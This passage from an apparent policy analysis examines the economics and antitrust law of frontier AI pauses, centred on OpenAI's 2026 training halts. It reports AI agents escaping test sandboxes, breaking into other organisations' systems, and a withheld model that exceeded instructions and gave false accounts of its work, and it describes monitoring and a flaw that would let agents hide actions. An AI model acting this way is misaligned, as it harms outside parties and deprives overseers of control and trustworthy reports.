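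A company would lose far more by keeping this promise than by pausing, since it would give up the race altogether. But OpenAI was a nonprofit without shareholders when it wrote the charter, and it kept the right to judge whether a rival deserved its help. The promise also covers only careful rivals, so a company that thought its competitors reckless could keep racing without breaking it.

OpenAI dealt with reckless competitors in its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. In the April 2025 version, it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It set itself four conditions:

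- It would confirm that the danger had really changed.
- It would acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- It would check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would still keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Google DeepMind included a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that its measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant developers provided similar protection, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

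Google's advertising business could pay for a pause, yet Google also made its safeguards depend on what other developers did. Doubts about the value of acting alone, or simple reluctance, therefore probably explain the conditions in these policies at least as much as a lack of money does.

Those doubts point to a difference from 2002 that has nothing to do with market power. Microsoft could get most of the benefit of its stand-down alone, because a more secure Windows protected its users whatever Apple or Linux programmers did. An AI developer worried about catastrophe may not be able to, even with plenty of cash and loyal customers. A safer Claude protects its users from some failures, but it can't stop a rival's model from attacking other people's computers or helping someone build a weapon.

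### Calls to slow down together

Anthropic called for a joint slowdown in a June 2026 essay about AI systems that might design their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic did not promise to do so.

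The conditions required several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop on the same terms and to be able to check that the others had stopped. The developers would also have to agree on what would start and end the pause and who would decide. Anthropic thought a pause by one company would only change which company was ahead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, had asked every developer to pause the training of its most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal but no developer paused, which supports Anthropic's doubts about voluntary action.

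The "Pacing the Frontier" statement followed in July, and in September Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to letting evaluators in, but it did not commit to slowing down alone.

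A joint slowdown would depend on evaluators to catch cheating, and Karpf doubted that they could do the job without government backing. He pointed out that banks accept supervisors in their offices because the law requires it, and that evaluators paid by the industry might seek jobs at the companies they inspected.

Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. That is 6 to 12 times as long as the Windows stand-down and much longer than any developer's current lead. A delay of that length would also be hard to reconcile with the rapid growth called for in Anthropic's prospectus, unless existing models could supply that growth. Developers therefore have a much stronger case for acting together on a slowdown this long than on one of a few weeks.

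OpenAI head Sam Altman, SpaceXAI head Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis all responded favourably on the day the essay appeared, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman welcomed consistent federal safety requirements and said the companies need not wait for new legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin work. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. OpenAI had paused some of its own model work in August, before any of this, so it evidently did not think every pause had to be joint.

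By November Amodei was asking for legislation. He proposed limiting how fast developers could use AI to improve AI. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait on its own. Amodei rejected a complete halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

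The voluntary wait is only 16% to 23% as long as the one Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. It may roughly indicate how long Anthropic thinks it can repeatedly wait while its rivals continue. But a company might also keep a first trial short to find out whether the procedure works. In its October roadmap, Anthropic also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

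### Whether rivals may lawfully agree

A joint slowdown would give AI developers something like the protection from competition that Microsoft had on the desktop, which is why it raises antitrust concerns.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A developer that decides on its own to pause has made no agreement, so Sacks was right that Anthropic and OpenAI don't need a waiver to slow down separately.

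Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without asking whether the agreement did any good. Felstead warns that an agreed pause could fall into the per se category because competitors who agree to stop developing and releasing products are restricting output, which courts ordinarily condemn.

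The rule of reason might not save the agreement either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since its worst dangers fall on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, and of triple damages if the company lost.

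The legal risk depends partly on the design of the pause. Felstead discusses Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's scheme, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and tells the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but companies have little assurance that others will join in. A formal contract would give more assurance but could be illegal per se. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and call the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

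To trust one another, developers need clear commitments, a duty to report dangerous results, inspections and penalties for cheating. But all of these would also help a plaintiff prove that the developers had made an agreement.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products and so reduced the value of subscriptions. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* contains no internal documents and relies on press reports and executives' public statements. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. The plaintiffs present this as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's unwillingness to wait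 for an exemption as proof that they intended to go ahead anyway.

The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement. The statements that Stan and Huamani quote support slower or safer development in general, without specifying how much slower or for how long. A detailed pause contract would be much clearer evidence of an agreement.

As a hypothetical example, if a court found that a two-month joint pause had cost each of 50 million subscribers $5 a month, the loss would be $500 million, which the law would triple to $1.5 billion in damages. That is less than half of what Anthropic spends on research computing in two months. But business customers, who provide most of Anthropic's revenue, could also bring claims.

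AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline shows, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether rivals should get special protection if they agreed to slow down for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One said that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress competition. Another worried that if officials or courts could excuse harm to competition for the sake of safety, other social goals might become excuses too.

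The Justice Department can already state in a business review letter whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement, and the Federal Trade Commission can issue advisory opinions. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes like these leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But sharing test methods or agreeing on safety standards is easier to defend than agreeing to stop development, and a favourable letter would not prevent state attorneys general or private customers from suing.

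A government rule would remove most of the legal difficulty. If Congress required every developer to stop when a model crossed a specified threshold, the companies would be obeying the law instead of conspiring. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the *Buist* plaintiffs do not object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The rule would also bind developers that did not want to slow down, though a US rule would not bind those in China. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

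### Whom a slowdown would favour

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because it would protect their position. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic uses fear to obtain rules that only it can easily meet. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, draws a comparison with drug companies that design an approval process too expensive for generic drugmakers. It objects particularly to restrictions on open-source AI, which would remove a cheap alternative to the leaders' products.

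Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it matters less to him than his commercial ambitions. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which already follows many of the practices it wants the law to require, and that Anthropic will revise them if they get in its way. In September, he also said that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

The timing partly fits this suspicion. Anthropic asked for joint action in June and September, before its share sale, and announced a delay of its own only after the sale. But warnings that AI development may need to slow down would help Anthropic sell shares only if investors believed that a slowdown would hurt its competitors more, or that a reputation for caution would attract customers and staff.

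Anthropic's side of the argument, given in a post on X preserved by The Code, is that it tries to design rules that slow frontier developers and favour smaller competitors. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below $500 million, and Anthropic has also asked for stricter government testing of frontier models than of weaker ones. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to burden small rivals with paperwork, but it is less convincing about larger rivals, because a rule that slowed every frontier developer equally would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead over them.

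Anthropic's larger rivals, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, welcomed Amodei's September proposal even though, by Karpf's account, Anthropic was winning at the time. A company that only wanted to overtake Anthropic would have had little reason to welcome it. The three may have feared the technology, or expected a slowdown to protect all four companies from newcomers. They also gave up very little by agreeing in principle, because nobody had yet asked them to stop on a particular date.

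## The training pauses and release delays of 2026, and what followed

OpenAI paused training on its most advanced models twice between July and October 2026 while its closest rivals carried on. During the second pause it also cancelled the release of a new model. Its revenue grew faster in those months than in the months before. This is the most direct test of whether a developer with close rivals can afford to stop, although both pauses were narrower than Microsoft's stand-down and mostly much shorter.

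| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from general release |
| June | Anthropic releases a safer version of Mythos, and the US government takes its best models off the market for twenty days |
| July | OpenAI restricts its research after its AI agents break into another company's systems |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on a model named Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause, with its largest run still on hold |
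| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the largest run |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 20–25 September | OpenAI halts training again |
| 28 September | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November | Anthropic postpones its next model after listing its shares |

In April, Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos, its strongest model for cybersecurity, and sold a safer version from June. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, said at the time that it was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic could keep training other models in the meantime. Its revenue grew by more than 140% in that quarter, despite the government's twenty-day withdrawal, but growth that fast could have hidden a large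 loss of sales.

### OpenAI's first pause

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume, as it explained on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

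OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI considers this stage one of the riskiest because it can give very capable models access to tools and networks.

OpenAI held back the largest run planned for later versions of Astra for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. If the hold on the largest run began with the breach, it lasted roughly four to eight weeks, two to four times as long as the pause reported in the headlines.

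Astra gave OpenAI another reason to slow down. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had promised in the framework to pause development at that point, and that it had never before paused development over safety.

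OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't publish a figure. Experts told Fortune that investigating the breach probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. Idle machines may have cost much more. OpenAI paid Microsoft about $204 million a week for research computing in 2025. At that rate, two weeks with all those machines idle would have cost about $400 million. The true cost was lower because smaller training runs and other research continued. If a quarter of the machines were idle, the pause cost about $100 million, the same as Gates's figure for the Windows stand-down.

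The monitoring that OpenAI added may cost more than the pause did. It adds roughly 20% to the computing that a monitored model uses to produce its output. Automatic detectors now check the model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems to investigate. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

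With a fixed supply of machines, that would reduce the monitored work by a sixth, which over a year equals stopping it entirely for two months. A developer can make up the loss by renting more machines, but that expense recurs every year, while a pause is temporary.

### The second pause and the withheld model

On 20 September, an agent in a closed test environment found a gap in the network filters and contacted a public chatbot outside. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. The company then halted training, evaluation and tool use with its latest models and announced the halt on 25 September.

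A few hours before that announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the disclosure and the pause together, but later accounts attribute the pause to the escape on 20 September.

Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted between 6 and 11 days. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. For three weeks, rivals relying on public statements would have thought training was still paused. A joint slowdown would need much faster reporting.

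OpenAI used the pause for work much like that of the Microsoft testers who attacked Windows in 2002. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then repaired the flaws the agents found. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that many other companies use. OpenAI also moved training into environments with no internet access, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Some of its computers therefore did security work during the pause. But 北京商报 reported that OpenAI would not restart the run in which the agent had escaped, so it lost at least some of the computing already used for that run.

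On 28 September, with training still halted, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the model was more willing than its predecessor to persist with a task, but also strayed beyond its instructions and sometimes gave false accounts of its work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay, but Stanciuc reported that OpenAI would not release the model and would work on making its next models safer instead.

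OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, on 17 November. Customers therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra model, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out.

### What rivals did

Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI's example in August. A week after OpenAI slowed work on Astra, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. It had also disclosed security incidents in July, but its models had internet access by mistake in those cases.

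On 1 September, Anthropic released updated models that interrupted legitimate work less often. It expected 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and about 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. The same day, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks. This gave customers who disliked such interruptions a new reason to choose Anthropic. But Anthropic was responding to complaints about its own earlier models, so it might have made these changes even if OpenAI hadn't paused.

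Anthropic may also have slowed some of its work. 北京商报 reported that after Anthropic's security incidents, the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused non-essential training. If this is right, about 3% of its employees took part in something like a small stand-down. The newspaper gave no source, and its report is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public position that it did not need to pause. But Anthropic might not have counted a halt to non-essential training as a pause.

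Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word essay arguing that superintelligent AI should be in as many hands as possible. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) described this as close to the opposite of OpenAI's position. Zuckerberg was arguing mainly against the concentration of AI in a few companies and governments, not about the speed of training, but the essay still suggests that Meta was not going to slow down because OpenAI had.

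The US government gave developers no reason to expect that rivals would have to wait for them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. But he was talking about the whole country, and OpenAI had already shown that one company could pause for two weeks.

Continuing at full speed also risked driving researchers away. On the day Bessent spoke, the researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were racing irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly supported his concerns about the danger. One resignation won't hurt a company of Anthropic's size, but developers compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety.

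### Customers and investors

OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That quarter, July to September, included all of the first pause and nearly all of the second. The second-quarter figures for OpenAI's growth and both companies' revenue come from 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

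| | Revenue, second quarter | Growth, second quarter | Revenue, third quarter | Growth, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6.7 billion | 18% | $10 billion | Nearly 50% |
| Anthropic | Over $11.5 billion | Over 140% | About $17 billion | About 47% |

OpenAI's growth therefore sped up in the quarter when it paused, while Anthropic's slowed sharply. Anthropic still added more revenue, about $5.5 billion compared with OpenAI's $3.3 billion. The two companies count revenue differently, so comparing each with its own previous quarter is safer than comparing them with each other.

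The pauses probably didn't cause this improvement, which owed more to OpenAI's new models and price cuts. But the figures rule out a mass departure of customers. If OpenAI had lost a fifth of its second-quarter revenue because of the pauses, it would have had to replace that and add another $3.3 billion in three months.

On the day of the August statement, foreign media reported that some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed by its second-quarter growth and wanted it to catch up with Anthropic, according to 刘. By November, OpenAI had paused twice and told the public that it expected to "hit pause" again, but it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in June. It had completed the first $11 billion of the round.

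OpenAI also put off its share listing until 2027. The Straits Times gives no reason, but there are many possible ones, including OpenAI's falling market share, large losses and several public security failures. If the pauses contributed, they delayed OpenAI's access to public investors, but the private funding round suggests it could still raise money.

### Why this does not mean that pausing is free

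Customers noticed little of either pause. ChatGPT and the service that lets businesses build OpenAI's models into their own software both stayed available throughout, whereas Cruise had withdrawn its service.

OpenAI also had a nearly finished model to sell. It released Astra 16 days after disclosing the first pause and said the model surpassed Anthropic's best (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). A developer that paused with no model ready to release would be a harder test of whether competing developers can afford to pause, because its customers would have to wait for its next model while rivals released theirs.

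A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and extra safety work had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks". Suppose Astra brought in an extra $500 million a month and was three weeks late. OpenAI would have lost about $350 million of sales in the quarter, and without the delay its revenue would have grown by 54% instead of 49%. A loss of that size would not show up in its results, though it would be more than three times what Microsoft spent on its stand-down.

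Revenue is a poor measure of what the pauses cost, because a developer can keep customers by cutting prices, which reduces its profits. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss widened slightly in the third quarter. In November, OpenAI charged 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). At that price, it needs 25% more use to earn the same revenue.

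Lower prices need not be a sign of weakness, however, because OpenAI might have cut them even if it had never paused. GPT-6.2 Astra does the same work with fewer output tokens, the word fragments that customers pay for, and it scored higher than its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

The pauses were also partial. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI's research had evidently continued to advance despite the restrictions. A developer that stopped all work on new models would fall behind faster than OpenAI did.

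A training pause delays models that customers have not yet seen. According to 刘, Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon but that the pause would affect later releases. The third quarter ended on 30 September, two days after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and a day before training resumed. Any sales lost by withholding that model would appear in the fourth quarter or later.

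The evidence from November on those later effects is mixed. OpenAI had been level with Anthropic on Epoch AI's index in October, but once Anthropic released Fable 5.2, OpenAI was up to ten weeks behind. The two pauses together took three to four weeks, and the largest run was delayed for longer, so they could account for part of that gap. But OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on the same test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. That comparison leaves out nine tasks on which Anthropic's system had switched to another model. The two companies had also been overtaking each other before either pause, so the gap may be unrelated to the pauses.

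### Whether safety was the real reason

Some people suspected that OpenAI was using safety to hide other problems. 刘 describes online commenters who pointed to recent departures among OpenAI's managers and wondered whether developers would start blaming safety whenever a training run went badly. Others thought the pause was marketing, since a company that calls its model dangerous also implies it is powerful. Outsiders could not inspect the training runs to find out whether these suspicions were right.

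This matters for judging how much a developer loses by pausing, as well as for judging OpenAI's honesty. If the paused runs were already failing, OpenAI gave up little by stopping them, and its experience would be poor evidence of what a developer would lose if its training was going well.

The evidence from August mostly counts against the suspicion. Astra came out soon afterwards and was among the best models in the world, which would be surprising if OpenAI's training had been in serious trouble. OpenAI held back the largest run for the later versions of Astra, and the suspicion is harder to dismiss there because the next version did fail its tests.

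The security problems were real. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which would be a strange excuse to invent because it exposes the company to blame. In a review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs, Reuters reported.

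The departures fit either explanation. According to Axios, those who had recently left included OpenAI's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams. They might have left because safety work was weak, and their departure would then have given OpenAI a reason to take safety more seriously.

Safety and commercial interest are hard to separate in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. A business that hands a long task to an AI agent wants it to follow instructions and report truthfully what it has done. A model that does neither is both unsafe and a bad product, and OpenAI could have lost customers by selling it. Withholding it may therefore have been less of a sacrifice than withholding a model customers would have liked. LinkedIn's 2011 halt was similar in that the company expected it to pay for itself.

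Others accepted OpenAI's motives but doubted its caution would last. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* called commercial pressure the real test. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that how long such efforts lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are aligned. OpenAI partly passed this test in September, when it paused again and withheld a model just before its annual developer conference, while investors were still waiting for it to catch up. But it alone decided when each pause should end, so outsiders can't tell whether it resumed because the work was finished or because of commercial pressure.

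### Next to Microsoft's stand-down

| | Microsoft, 2002 | OpenAI, first pause | OpenAI, second pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A little over eight weeks | Two weeks, or roughly four to eight for the largest run | 6 to 11 days |
| What stopped | Most new work on Windows | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and riskier uses of models in research | Training, evaluation and tool use with the latest models |
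| What carried on | Sales, and development in other divisions | Sales, smaller training runs and other research | Sales and security testing |
| Direct cost | More than $100 million | Undisclosed, up to about $400 million at 2025 rates | Undisclosed, up to about $320 million at 2025 rates |
| Effect on the next product | Explains about two months of a longer delay | Astra a few weeks late | No GPT-6.1 Astra |

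The upper estimates for OpenAI assume that every research computer it rented from Microsoft in 2025 stood idle, which did not happen. They also leave out computers it rented from other companies and the growth in its spending since 2025.

Microsoft reassigned staff to security work, while OpenAI mainly restricted what its models could do. OpenAI described its security work as a substantial engineering effort but did not disclose how many people it reassigned. AI agents did much of the searching for flaws during the second pause, which may be one reason it was so short.

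The two companies' repairs also benefited different people. Microsoft was improving a product, so customers who bought the new server system benefited directly. OpenAI was mainly securing the places where it trains and tests its models. That protects outsiders such as Hugging Face more than it protects ChatGPT users, so customers had less reason to reward OpenAI for it. OpenAI still had a commercial interest in preventing another breach, which could have brought lawsuits, regulation or more resignations.

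A pause of a given length also takes up more of the release cycle in AI than it did in operating systems. About three years passed between Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003, so the stand-down took up roughly a twentieth of the time between versions. Only 75 days passed between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A two-week pause would take up about a fifth of that time, and a halt as long as Microsoft's about four-fifths. During the longer halt, a rival releasing models as quickly as OpenAI could complete most of a release cycle.
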